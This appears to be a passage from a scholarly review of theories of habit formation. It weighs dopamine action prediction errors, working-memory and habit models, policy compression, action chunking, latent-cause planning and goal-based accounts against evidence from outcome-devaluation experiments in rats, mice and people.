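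The signal is a little less clearly independent of reward than the table suggests. Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice whose recordings responded to reward, on the grounds that this does not happen in the tail, and used microscopy to check the fibres' positions in six of them. Task events explained only about 5.5% of the variation in the tail's dopamine in a typical mouse, compared with 31% in the ventral striatum. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to air puffs and loud sounds, and interpret it as a threat signal. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threat in the same mice, and suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

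Collingwood fitted five models to the same recordings and found that action prediction errors described them better than reward prediction errors did. Collingwood's model also follows the signal from moment to moment within a trial, which the earlier models could not. However, the thesis is not a fully independent check, because Bogacz supervised it.

### Working memory and habit in people

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reached a similar conclusion about people, using seven datasets with 594 participants, including children, older adults and patients with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, participants learned which of three keys went with each picture and saw truthful feedback ("correct" or "incorrect") after every press. Each block contained two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times. Participants learned almost at once with two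 pictures but improved slowly with six.

Earlier models attributed this pattern to two processes. Working memory stores an answer immediately, but it holds only a few answers and soon loses them. A slower model-free process builds up a cached value for each key. Collins tested for the slow process by examining mistakes. Each picture had two wrong keys, and a person who had already pressed one of them several times should have learned to avoid it and so made new mistakes more often with the other. People made this adjustment when there were few pictures, but with six pictures it disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets, late mistakes in the larger blocks tended to repeat the wrong key that the person had pressed more often.

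Cached values do not easily produce this result. Even if the slow process ignored failures, working memory would still steer people away from some of their recent mistakes, so something else must have led people to repeat them. In the best-fitting model, the slow process treated "incorrect" as if it were "correct". Suppose a key starts at 0.5 and α is 0.1. Two failed presses lower the key's cached value to 0.405, but they raise its strength to 0.595 in Collins's model, which updates the pressed key by the same rule that Miller and colleagues use for the chosen action.

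A model combining working memory and habit fitted better than models combining working memory and cached values in all six datasets. In a seventh dataset, 34 people received misleading feedback on 8% or 23% of presses, depending on the block. The habit model also fitted better there, even though misleading feedback ought to favour a process that averages rewards over time.

Collins also used simulations to explain why researchers might have mistaken habit for reward learning. In a choice between two options, one of which paid off more often, the habit process on its own performed at chance. When working memory had half the weight in each decision, it led to the better option being chosen often enough for the habit process to learn that preference. The resulting policy resembled that of a cached-value learner. The two processes are therefore hard to distinguish in an experiment with only one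 wrong answer, and most laboratory tasks of this kind offer only two options.

This does not rule out cached values. A model with all three processes fitted worse than Collins's but could still reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and Collins accepts that other tasks might reveal a contribution from reward learning. She also cites experiments in which people were tested after a delay, when working memory could no longer help, and chose much as standard reinforcement learning predicts. In the simulations, however, a habit process that had earlier had help from working memory could make similar choices, so reward learning may not be needed to explain those results.

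Other recent modelling supports the doubts about cached values more clearly than it supports repetition. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) examined people who chose repeatedly among four keys that gave between 1 and 100 points. The latest reward replaced the stored value of the chosen key, as a working-memory account predicts, but the values of the other three keys moved gradually towards an average of recent rewards. People therefore did average rewards slowly, but in a way that neither theory predicts. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, also question whether a few gradually updated values can summarise past rewards and drive later choices. Their team includes Daw and Miller, who had proposed the rival accounts of habit.

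### Whether the learned link passes the test for a habit

The mouse experiments make a good case that dopamine in the tail of the striatum strengthens a link between a sound and an action. Calling that link a habit is a further inference. Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the link should survive devaluation because it contains no information about the outcome. This prediction follows from the models, but they did not run a devaluation test to check it.

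Their task would also make such a test hard to interpret. Both side ports delivered the same water, so a mouse that had drunk its fill would have no reason to switch sides. It might stop working altogether, but if it started a trial, it could go to the usual port even if it were perfectly goal-directed. A clearer test would offer a different drink at each port and devalue one of them. But long-trained rats have tended to remain goal-directed in that arrangement, where two actions have two different outcomes.

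It is also unclear whether action prediction errors occur in the dorsolateral striatum, the region that the classic evidence on habits and Bogacz's model concern. When Greenstreet and colleagues recorded from the back of that region, just in front of the tail, they found dopamine responses to reward. They point out that other researchers have seen strong movement-related signals in the dorsolateral striatum that could be action prediction errors, but nobody has yet run the same tests on those signals.

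In Collins's experiments, too, the word "habit" refers to a learning rule. People saw each picture at most 15 times, and no outcome was devalued. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) explicitly treats a bias towards repeated actions as a different mechanism from the stimulus-response links that devaluation studies typically find, though one that may contribute to habits.

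Direct attempts to link repetition with sensitivity to devaluation in people have given conflicting results. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) reports that a model in which repetition alone builds habits accounted for people's behaviour, with habit strength depending on how many times they had performed a sequence. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found that extra repetition made responses feel more automatic but did not make them less sensitive to a change in the outcome's value. One possible reason is that habits of this kind take weeks or months to build, so the training was far too short.

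Outside the laboratory, reward appears to have some effect of its own. *Effects of behavioral performance, intrinsic reward value, and context stability* (2022) followed people who were trying to fill half their dinner plate with vegetables. Those who did this more often and ate in a stable setting reported stronger habits. So did those who found it more rewarding, though this association was considerably weaker. The study measured habit by self-report, and people may repeat what they enjoy, so it can't establish which factor builds the habit.

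To separate the effects of repetition and reward, an experiment must vary how often people perform an action without varying what they gain from it. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, designed two tasks to do this. Actions that people had chosen more often in training showed greater habit strength at test, as the repetition theory predicts. But a person's habit strength on this measure had little relation to their habit strength on measures based on value.

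## The view that fixed responses are compressed behaviour

The compression view offers a reason why evolution would have favoured animals whose responses become fixed, whereas repetition may explain only how this happens. Telling situations apart and matching a response to each takes memory, attention and time. An agent short of these does best by responding alike in many situations and distinguishing between them only when the benefit outweighs the effort. Its common response will usually be right, and its occasional mistakes are a smaller loss than the effort of avoiding them.

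*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) treats every agent as a channel that carries information from the situation to the action. An agent with no capacity is purely habitual and always gives its default response, while one with unlimited capacity is the perfectly rational chooser of economics textbooks. Real agents, human or artificial, fall between these extremes.

### The best policy for an agent with limited capacity

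Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure how much an agent's actions depend on its situation by the agent's policy complexity:

I(S;A) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log₂[π(a|s) / P(a)]

P(s) is how often situation s occurs, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in that situation, and P(a) is how often it takes that action overall. A rat that always presses the left lever has a policy complexity of zero, and so does one that presses at random. A rat that presses left for one of two equally common signals and right for the other has a policy complexity of one bit.

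The agent's problem is to earn as much as it can without exceeding its capacity. Mathematicians usually solve such problems by turning the limit into a price, so that the agent maximises

β × average reward − policy complexity

where β is larger when information is cheap. From here on the logarithms are natural ones, which changes only the unit of information. Now move a little probability from one action to another in the same situation. If the policy is already the best available, the move cannot help, so the quantity

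βQ(s,a) − log[π(a|s) / P(a)]

must be equal for all the actions that the agent uses there. Q(s,a) is the expected reward. (The move also changes P(a), but for a very small move the effects of this cancel.) Rearranging gives the optimal policy:

π(a|s) ∝ exp[βQ(s,a) + log P(a)]

The first term favours actions that bring high reward in this situation, and the second favours those the agent takes often in general. An agent with more capacity has a higher β, which gives the first term more weight. At β = 0, only the default remains. As *Decision, Inference, and Information* notes, the solution refers to itself, because P(a) is the average of π(a|s) over all situations. One can find it by guessing P(a), computing the policy, recalculating P(a) from the policy, and repeating the last two steps until nothing changes.

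Suppose a light comes on in 90% of trials and means that the left lever pays 1, while a tone sounds in the other 10% and means that the right lever pays 1. The wrong lever pays nothing. Start with an agent that hardly ever presses right, so that its overall probability of doing so is a tiny number ε. In one round of the calculation, the formula multiplies this probability by about e^β for the tone and divides it by about e^β for the light. The new overall probability is

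ε × (0.1e^β + 0.9e^−β)

If the bracket is less than 1, pressing right becomes rarer with each round and eventually disappears. This happens whenever e^β is between 1 and 9, so for any positive β below ln 9, or about 2.2. The best policy is then to press left whatever the tone, which earns 0.9 per trial.

At β = 3, the calculation converges to the agent pressing left on 94.2% of all trials. When the tone sounds, the default favours left by log(0.942/0.058) = 2.79, and the reward favours right by 3. The agent therefore presses left 45% of the time, even though left is never rewarded after the tone. After the light, it presses left 99.7% of the time. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.997 + 0.1 × 0.553, or 0.953.

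| β | Average reward | Presses left after the tone | Policy complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 45% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 16% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 6% | 0.41 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0% | 0.47 |

An ordinary learner with β = 3 but no default term would press the wrong lever on about 5% of trials after either signal. It would earn the same 0.953, but its policy would need 0.30 bits. The compressed policy needs about a third less information because it makes most of its mistakes in the rare situation.

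### Do people and mice make this trade?

Lai and Gershman tested these predictions on 200 people online. In each of three tasks, people learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In the first task, one picture appeared three times as often as the others in some blocks. When people made mistakes on the rarer pictures, they tended to press the key that belonged to the common one, although the other wrong key brought just as much reward. The effect was small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rarer pictures.

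In the second task, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was just as good. People preferred the shared key, and they earned more with a less complex policy than in blocks where every picture had its own key. In the third task, two pictures shared a key and the third needed a different one. When the experimenters cut the time limit from two seconds to one, policy complexity fell by about half a standard deviation and so did reward. People pressed the shared key more often for the picture that needed the other key, as expected if time pressure reduces capacity.

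People with more complex policies also took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67 across the tasks. Lai and Gershman compared their model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a model that combined reinforcement learning and working memory. Neither of these models predicted the preference for common keys or the link between complexity and slower responses. However, most people earned less than the best policy of the same complexity would have earned, so compression did not account for all of their mistakes.

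An agent can also simplify its decisions by considering fewer actions. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, point out that a policy using N actions can carry at most log₂N bits about the situation, so an agent with little capacity loses little by ignoring most of its options. In their experiment, people adjusted both the number of actions they considered and the complexity of their policies, and earned close to the best attainable reward.

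*Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (Gershman and Lak, 2024) reports similar evidence from a new analysis of earlier recordings of five mice. The mice turned a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a striped pattern. The pattern was sometimes faint, and correct answers on one side earned twice as much water as on the other. In a typical session, the mice earned within 3.1% of the maximum possible for any policy of the same complexity.

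Gershman and Lak also studied dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Each choice has a policy cost, log[π(a|s)/P(a)], which is high when the mouse reliably makes that choice for this stimulus but seldom makes it otherwise. After allowing for how much water the mouse received and how much it could expect, the dopamine response to the outcome was weaker when the policy cost was higher. If this response drives learning, the brain reinforces unusual responses less than their rewards alone would warrant, and so gradually favours simpler policies. Policy cost and reward were correlated (r = 0.53), which makes their effects harder to separate, although including policy cost improved the fit.

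Most of this evidence is also compatible with a simple tendency to repeat past actions. The two ideas are close, as the artificial agent in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) shows. It learns its default by the rule that Miller and colleagues use to update habit strength, except that it keeps one default for all situations instead of one for each. An animal that added a repetition bias to its reward estimates could show the preference for common keys without any limit on capacity, and it would rely on that bias more when it had no time to work out the rewards. The dopamine result is harder to explain this way, because a tendency to repeat actions gives no reason for the response to reward to shrink.

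### A default that depends on the situation

A more serious problem is that policy complexity measures the wrong kind of simplicity. The default P(a) does not depend on the situation, whereas a habit in the laboratory depends on a particular stimulus. After pellets had made them ill, Turner and Balleine's rats still mostly pressed the lever that matched the signal. A rat that always presses the matching lever for each of two equally common signals has a policy complexity of one bit, the maximum for two levers. It uses all the information in the signal and ignores only the value of the pellet.

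Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built an agent whose default can respond to some features of the situation and ignore others. Under the minimum description length principle, the best account of some data is the one with the shortest total description, counting both a general rule and its exceptions. For instance, a year of someone's morning journeys might be described as "goes to the office" plus a short list of the dates when they didn't. A rule that also covered those dates would leave no exceptions but would itself be longer.

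In the agent, the data are its own behaviour. A default network supplies the rule, and a control network departs from it where necessary. Together they maximise

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

The first term is expected reward. L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy, L(π|π₀) is the extent to which the control policy disagrees with it, and λ sets the weight of both penalties. The agent measures disagreement in each situation as

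Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

This is the same calculation as policy cost averaged over actions, with the default network's π₀(a|s) in place of P(a).

Both networks are recurrent, meaning they carry information forward from one moment to the next. They have the same size and structure and receive the same inputs, including the current goal. The control network learns to earn reward without straying far from the default network, and it alone decides what the agent does. The default network learns to imitate the control network, but random noise disturbs its connections, and training penalises it for making them precise enough to overcome the noise. It therefore keeps only the distinctions that help it predict most of the control network's behaviour.

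The designers included the penalty because simple rules carry over to new tasks. In one test, the agent first learned to reach half the squares in a small four-room maze and then had to reach the other half. It found the shortest routes to the new squares in fewer attempts than a similar agent without the complexity penalty. In another test, a simulated walker was quicker to learn to run if it had already learned to stand and walk.

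#### The frequent goal

The clearest simulation of a habit uses the same proportions as the example of the light and the tone. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, describes it. In each of 30,000 episodes, the agent started on a random square of the maze and received a cue to go to either the top-left corner (90% of episodes) or the bottom-right corner (10%). After training, it could reach either corner from any square.

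The experimenters then removed the control network and let the default network act. The agent ignored the cue and always headed for the frequent goal. It could still find its way there, so the default network had kept information about where the agent was but discarded information about where it was supposed to go. Moskovitz and colleagues compare this with people with damage to the prefrontal cortex who tend to end up at familiar places when asked to go elsewhere.

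The default policy here looks much more like a habit than a single response given everywhere would. It produces different movements in different squares, but a change of goal has no effect on it. When the agent learned to read colour words on 80% of trials and name the ink colour on the rest, the default network also ignored the goal and responded only to the word. When the ink and the word disagreed, the control network had to override that response and took longer to answer, as people do in this test.

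#### Longer training

In the second simulation, an agent could press a lever or choose leisure. Half of the presses gave a reward of 1, and leisure always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped giving rewards. The agent then had 750 trials to adjust, and the longer it had trained, the more slowly it stopped pressing.

At first, only the control network favours pressing, so the agent can easily change its behaviour. With further training, the default network comes to favour pressing too. The control network then incurs a penalty for differing from the default network whenever it selects another action, which keeps the agent pressing after the reward has gone. Removing the default network reduced this effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum partly protects rats from becoming inflexible.

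Moskovitz and colleagues call this contingency degradation, although in the usual procedure pressing still produces food. (In a second version of the simulation, leisure also began to give an extra reward of 1 half the time, as in an omission test.) The agent saw the results of its choices throughout, so the simulation demonstrates slow relearning. Moskovitz and colleagues did not run an outcome devaluation test.

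This result is in some tension with the claim that compression helps an agent adapt. Moskovitz and colleagues reply that a tendency to generalise from experience helps on average, and that experimenters can always construct a case where it hurts. This answer is fair if the environment usually resembles the tasks on which the agent trained, but it makes the benefit of habits depend on that assumption.

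#### Where the division comes from

The most impressive feature of the simulations is that the default network comes to ignore goals without being explicitly designed to. Earlier programs of this kind produced a similar division of labour by withholding some of the inputs from the default network. But the designers did choose to have two networks, to make one imitate the other, and to penalise only the imitator for complexity. Without that penalty, the default network nearly always selects the correct action, and the control network has little to overrule. If the penalty is very large, the default network's behaviour becomes almost random. At intermediate penalties, the default network captures frequent behaviour and leaves out the rest.

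In a two-step game like the one Gillan and colleagues used, the default network behaved like a model-free learner and the control network like a model-based one, but only with what Moskovitz and colleagues call "carefully-chosen parameterizations". With most settings, both networks showed a mixture of the two. Moskovitz and colleagues regard this as a strength, since people and animals show mixtures too, but it means that compression alone does not predict a model-free habit system alongside a model-based planner.

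### Habits that narrow a planner's options

In the agents described so far, the default competes with the goal-directed choice. It has a more constructive role in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024). The agent in this paper is a simulated robot that sees through a camera and can move in any direction through a T-shaped maze. It plans by searching for an "intention", a set of four numbers that a shared network turns into movement, because there are infinitely many possible movements and it cannot compare them all.

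Each intention is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. The habit system computes one directly from what the robot sees and has recently seen. The goal-directed system looks for another, whose predicted future view matches an image of the goal. During this search it pays a penalty for moving away from the habitual intention, so it begins with movements that have worked before. The robot acts on an average of the two:

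z = (z_habit/σ²_habit + z_goal/σ²_goal) / (1/σ²_habit + 1/σ²_goal)

Each σ² is a variance, so the more certain intention has more influence, as in Bogacz's model. The search stops as soon as the combined intention is precise enough. A robot with a very precise habit therefore plans for only one step before it moves, which is how practice makes it faster.

Han and colleagues first set the reward at 1,000 for the left exit and 500 for the right. They then reduced the left exit's reward to zero and gave the robot an image of the right exit as its goal. Robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training mostly switched to the right exit within two trials. Those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps switched less often, and some set off towards the left exit and then turned round.

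Over a longer period, robots with more training took longer to relearn the task. But their habits became less certain after the change, and they relied more on the goal-directed system. Part of the delay came from this system, which also took longer to adjust, so slow relearning alone does not show that a habit has persisted.

Another experiment showed the benefit of habits. Both exits gave equal rewards, and the robots learned to use both. The researchers switched off learning and gave 12 robots goals for which they had never been rewarded, such as reaching a point in the middle of the maze or seeing as much red as possible. The robots succeeded most of the time. In *Simplicity versus adaptability*, a news article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, Jun Tani, one of the model's designers, explains that considering every possible action would take a lot of computation, so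 habits narrow down the options.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that, under this arrangement, the robot may fail to reach places that its habits never take it near. Their example is a player who has only practised winning but wants to lose on purpose to a weaker opponent. To do something so unlike its habits, the robot would have to learn more or search through raw movements, both of which take longer.

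### From "compression is efficient" to "this is why brains have habits"

These models give good reason to think that a default response can be useful. But the efficiency of compression can explain why brains have habits only if the responses it favours match the behaviour psychologists call habitual, and in several respects they match poorly.

The most important mismatch is that compression does not explain why an agent would keep responding after devaluation. Suppose pressing a lever was always right and is now always wrong, because the food makes the rat ill. Never pressing is exactly as simple as always pressing, since both policies have a complexity of zero. An agent that found the best policy for its capacity would therefore stop pressing at once, however small that capacity was. Compression explains why an agent might fail to distinguish between situations, but here the response is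 wrong in all of them.

The formula produces persistence only with the added assumption that the default changes slowly. Suppose the rat now values pressing at 0 and grooming at 1, has a β of 3, and still has the default it acquired in training. If that default gave pressing a probability of 0.95, the rat would press 49% of the time after devaluation. If longer training had raised the default to 0.99, it would press 83% of the time. This explains the effect of overtraining neatly, but the rat persists because its default still reflects past repetition. Efficiency explains at most why the rat has a default at all.

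Compression does predict persistence directly if the value of the food keeps changing. Suppose a rat is hungry on 90% of its visits to the lever and full on the other 10%, and that it should press when hungry and groom when full. Its hunger is then part of the situation, so the figures in the table apply. With a β of 2, the best policy is to press even when full. In ordinary devaluation experiments, however, the food loses its value only after training, so the rat has had no opportunity to learn that distinguishing between the two states is not worth the effort.

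It is also unclear whether habits save a resource that is scarce in the brain. Lai and Gershman distinguish the information in a policy from the number of operations needed to carry it out. Planning takes more operations than looking up a stored value, but it does not necessarily produce a more complex policy, so a limit on policy complexity gives no general reason to prefer habits to planning. The agent that Moskovitz and colleagues designed runs both of its networks at every step, so its default saves no computation. They say they value simplicity because it helps generalisation, and they do not assume a fixed limit on the brain's resources. Han and colleagues' robot does save computation, because it can cut its search short. "Efficient" therefore means something different in each model, and evidence for one kind of efficiency is not evidence for the others.

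Compression may not be worthwhile even where it saves something. Wu and Sims trained their agent in a series of 20 grid worlds, each with a different arrangement of hazards (holes or a cliff). With a heavier penalty on complexity, the agent's reward fell less after each change, but it was also lower once the agent had had time to adapt. The fall may have been smaller partly because a compressed agent had less reward to lose. Compression would suit an animal whose surroundings change often and harm one whose surroundings stay the same for long periods. Yet long, unchanging training is supposed to produce habits in the laboratory. Lai and Gershman also cite evidence that people sometimes prefer more complex policies, for instance in games without explicit rewards, perhaps because such policies give them more control.

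An experiment could test the inference more directly by varying how often a food loses its value during training. If habits are compressed behaviour, rats that found the food worthless on a tenth of their visits should press more when full than rats that found it worthless on half of them, even after equal practice at responding correctly in both states. In people, time pressure should increase the difference. Lai and Gershman's three tasks come closest to this test, but they varied the frequency of pictures and keys, not the value of what people were working for. Their results support the idea that people simplify their policies, but do not establish that the same process makes a response persist after its goal has lost its value, or that limited capacity makes such responses inevitable.

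## The view that apparent habits are still goal-directed

Some researchers think that the planner that produces goal-directed action could, by itself, produce most of the behaviour that cached values, habit strength and a compressed default are added to explain. The planner might choose whole sequences of actions without checking each step, mispredict what an action will now bring, or pursue a goal other than the outcome that the experimenter devalued.

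### The argument from null results

The devaluation test leaves room for these explanations because experimenters infer a habit when devaluation makes no difference. Balleine and Dezfouli object that this means "asserting the null hypothesis", that is, treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. With eight rats in each group, a standard statistical test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about 85% of the time. Even when devaluation really has no effect, the result does not show why.

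Comparing different amounts of training gives better evidence. Dezfouli and Balleine, in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, trained 32 rats to press a lever for sucrose solution until they had earned either 120 or 360 deliveries. Before the test, half of the rats at each level of training ate their fill of sucrose and the other half ate ordinary chow. Eating sucrose reduced pressing in the rats trained to 120 deliveries but not in those trained to 360, and the two effects differed significantly. When the same rats then took an omission test, in which each press delayed the sucrose by ten seconds, again only those trained to 120 deliveries adjusted.

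The effect of devaluation changed with training, so an insensitive test cannot explain the whole pattern. But the change could have come from a habit system or from an effect of training on the planner.

### Action chunks

Dezfouli and Balleine propose that long training joins actions into sequences, or chunks. A goal-directed system chooses the chunk, and each action then triggers the next without any check on its outcome. They cite an experiment in which a monkey learned to push three buttons in a fixed order as each lit up. When the third light appeared somewhere new, the monkey still pushed the old third button on the first trial and sometimes on the second.

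Running actions together saves time, but the next action will occasionally be the wrong one. In their model, a chunk forms when

expected loss from not checking < τ × R̄

where τ is now the time saved and R̄ is again the average reward per second.

Suppose a rat has just emptied the food magazine, and pressing the lever again is the best next step 19 times in 20. The other time, something else would have been better by 0.4 of a pellet, so pressing without checking loses 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02 pellets, on average. Suppose it also saves 0.3 seconds. If the rat earns 0.05 pellets a second early in training, that time is worth 0.015 pellets, so the rat should check. Once it earns 0.2 pellets a second, the time is worth 0.06 pellets, and entering the magazine and pressing the lever become a chunk.

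If the experimenter now makes the pellets worthless, the rat still presses after entering the magazine. The goal-directed system continues to control whether the rat starts the chunk, but it relies on the total reward the chunk has brought in the past and the value of the situation in which the chunk ends. The pellet comes in the middle of the chunk, between magazine entry and the next press, so its new value has no immediate effect.

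The rat doesn't update the expected loss while it is running the chunk, so the loss stays at 0.02 pellets. R̄ falls, however, because no pellets arrive during the test. Once R̄ drops below about 0.067 pellets a second, the time saved is worth less than 0.02 pellets. The chunk then breaks up, and the rat evaluates pressing separately and stops. In Dezfouli and Balleine's simulations, an agent with 3,000 choices of training reduced its pressing immediately after devaluation, while one with 9,000 continued until its chunk broke up.

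Cached values can also make an agent insensitive to devaluation, but the two accounts differ elsewhere:

| Test after long training | Action chunks | Cached values |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing delays the food | Pressing continues until average reward falls | Pressing declines as its value falls |
| Food comes equally often without pressing | Pressing continues | Pressing declines as other actions gain value |
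| The animal starts partway through its routine | Goal-directed at once | Still habitual |
| The outcome of a whole sequence loses its value | The animal starts the sequence less often | The sequence continues until the animal gets feedback |
| Cues come in random order | Responses get little faster with practice | Responses get faster with practice |

The prediction about speed in the last column comes from Keramati and colleagues' version of the theory. The available evidence mostly favours chunks. Overtrained rats keep pressing in omission tests, and people, monkeys and rodents respond faster to cues in a repeating order than in a random one. In an experiment that Dezfouli and Balleine cite, rats performed two actions in one order for one food and in the opposite order for another. When one food lost its value, the rats less often performed the sequence that earned it. Garr and Delamater's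 rats likewise remained sensitive to devaluation after 60 days of practising a sequence. The prediction about free food is harder to test, because free food tends to suppress pressing anyway.

The explanation of devaluation depends heavily on where a chunk begins. If the rat joined pressing to the magazine entry that follows it, the chunk would end with the pellet, and pressing should remain sensitive to the pellet's value. Chunking is also difficult to reconcile with the behaviour of Turner and Balleine's rats, which mostly pressed the lever that matched the current signal. Their first press after a signal began must have depended on the signal and not just on the previous action. If the planner evaluates a chunk by the total reward it has brought, without representing which food supplied it, the model still contains something very like a cached value.

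In their later work, Balleine and Dezfouli give stimuli a role in goal-directed action too. Rats learned to alternate between two actions, each of which earned a different food. After the rats had stopped responding because no food came, the experimenters gave them the food that the first action had earned. The rats then performed the second action, which normally came next, rather than the first. Devaluing the first food did not prevent this. In a similar experiment, the rats performed the prompted action less vigorously when the food it earned had been devalued. A stimulus apparently brought an action to mind, and the value of that action's outcome then affected how vigorously the rats performed it.

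### Hidden causes

A planner can also persist because it infers that the devaluation does not apply. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, built an agent with no cached values and no tendency to repeat itself. It has a model of how good each state is, but has to learn which actions lead to which states. It assumes that these links may differ between situations it cannot observe directly, called hidden or latent causes, so it keeps a separate set of links for each situation and uses Bayes' rule to infer which one it is in.

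There is evidence that animals separate their experiences in this way. A rat that has stopped responding to a tone because food no longer follows it may start again in another place, as if it had learned that the tone was useless only where the food had stopped. Garrett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to devaluation. If a rat assigns the illness used to devalue the pellets to a different situation from lever pressing, it can still expect a press to bring a good pellet, and press for that reason rather than out of habit.

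The simulated agent first had 30 or 60 trials in which pressing a lever led to a pellet and eating the pellet led to pleasure. It then had 15 trials without the lever in which eating a pellet led to illness, along with 15 exposures to the chamber without food. Control agents became ill without having eaten a pellet. Each agent then took one test with the lever and one with free pellets. Each condition had 20 simulations.

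After 30 training trials, agents that had learned to associate pellets with illness pressed the lever much less than the controls (p < 0.001). After 60, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.16). In both cases they avoided the free pellets. When an animal keeps pressing for food that it avoids when the food is free, experimenters usually take this as evidence of habit, because the animal evidently knows that the food is bad. The simulated agents avoided the free pellets because a test without a lever resembled the illness trials, so they applied what they had learned in those trials. When the lever was present, they went back to the rules from training.

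Longer training had this effect because it made the illness more surprising. Suppose an agent estimates the chance of illness by counting past outcomes, starting with one imaginary case of pleasure and one of illness. After 30 good pellets, it puts the chance that the next will make it ill at 1 in 32, and after 60, at 1 in 62. The simulated agents are initially biased towards explaining everything by a single situation, but a large enough surprise can outweigh that bias and lead them to infer that the situation has changed. The long-trained agents therefore assigned more of the illness trials to a new situation, which left their old belief about pellets intact.

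The agent also reproduced a result from Bouton and colleagues. Rats made ill in the training chamber pressed less in the lever test, while rats made ill elsewhere pressed as much as the controls, though they still refused the pellets. A basic cached-value agent would press as much as the controls in both cases.

The simulations show that a planner could behave like this, not that rats do. Garrett and colleagues also concede that their account fits other tests less well. A full rat should be able to tell from its fullness that the situation has changed, and so press less. Yet Dezfouli and Balleine's overtrained rats kept pressing after eating their fill of sucrose. An agent that infers a new situation when pressing no longer affects food delivery should also press less, because it would not yet expect pressing to work there. Hidden causes may therefore explain some of the results with illness,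 but probably not habits in general. Daw, who also helped develop the cached-value theory, and his co-authors think the brain probably uses simpler methods alongside planning.

A further test could use a sound that the rat heard only during the illness trials. If the rat is still goal-directed, playing the sound when the lever returns should make it more likely to apply what it learned in those trials, and so press less. The sound would not change a cached value of pressing. The experiment would need control rats that heard the sound while ill but had not eaten pellets, since a sound associated with nausea might suppress any activity.

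### Unnoticed goals

People may keep responding after an outcome is devalued because the response serves another goal that the experimenter left unchanged. In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues argue that a devaluation test is valid only if it is sensitive enough and targets the outcomes that might control behaviour. A participant might, for example, keep pressing to avoid the effort of learning a new rule, or because the instructions seemed to ask for it.

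*On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* (De Houwer, 2019) discusses a computer game in which people press keys to produce pictures of fruit, some of which earn points. People sometimes keep pressing for fruits that no longer earn anything, which looks like a habit. But in a new version of the game, changing the value of the points did affect their responses, which suggests that they were playing for points all along. The new version also reversed every value and deducted points for mistakes, so the comparison is imperfect.

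Another example is a study in which people who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it there even when it was stale, while other people ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. De Houwer suggests that a film may feel incomplete to regular popcorn eaters without popcorn, which would give them a reason to put up with the taste.

Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, extend this argument to all habits. They point out that habitual behaviour responds to changes in how valuable a goal is and how likely the action is to achieve it. They argue that it responds slowly because practised people pay less attention to the consequences. In their view, a habit that persists after its original goal is gone has probably become attached to another goal. For instance, a professor who heads for an entrance he knows is closed may still have the goal of using it.

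Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, reply that habits and goals are separate but interact. In their account, the surroundings bring a habitual response to mind directly, but people can override it if they have the time and motivation. In a two-week study they describe, people with stronger exercise habits were more active than others on days when they had little intention of exercising, but not on days when their intentions were strong.

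Wood and colleagues rely mainly on cases where one change affects habits and another affects goals. In a second popcorn study, people watched music videos in a darkened meeting room, and even those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate less stale popcorn than fresh. This result also fits De Houwer's suggestion, because watching music videos in a meeting room lacks the ritual of a trip to the cinema. Wood and colleagues object that regular eaters would have reported liking the stale popcorn more if they had valued it. This objection is not strong, because someone can dislike the taste and still value the ritual.

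An experiment with an arbitrary cue is harder to explain by goals. Hungry people practised choosing carrots whenever an abstract image appeared, and later chose between carrots and M&Ms. After long practice, they chose carrots more often when the image was on the screen than when it wasn't. The image had no obvious connection with health or hunger, so there is little reason to think it changed what they wanted to eat. But it might have reminded them of the task they had practised and of what the experimenter had wanted then.

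### Whether any observation could count against unnoticed goals

Wood and colleagues argue that the goal account is unfalsifiable in practice, because if an experiment rules out one goal, its defenders can always suggest another. This is true of the claim that every action must have some goal, but a claim about a particular goal can be shown to be false. For example, if regular popcorn eaters eat stale popcorn because they want a complete cinema experience, those who want it more should eat more, and making the experience feel complete in another way should make them eat less.

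De Houwer accepts this standard. He says that researchers should accept that a behaviour is habitual if further studies don't support a goal-directed explanation. Wood and colleagues quote the phrase "irrefutable claim" from this argument as if he were conceding a weakness in his own position. The complaint applies more to Kruglanski and Szumowska, because they rule out purposeless behaviour altogether.

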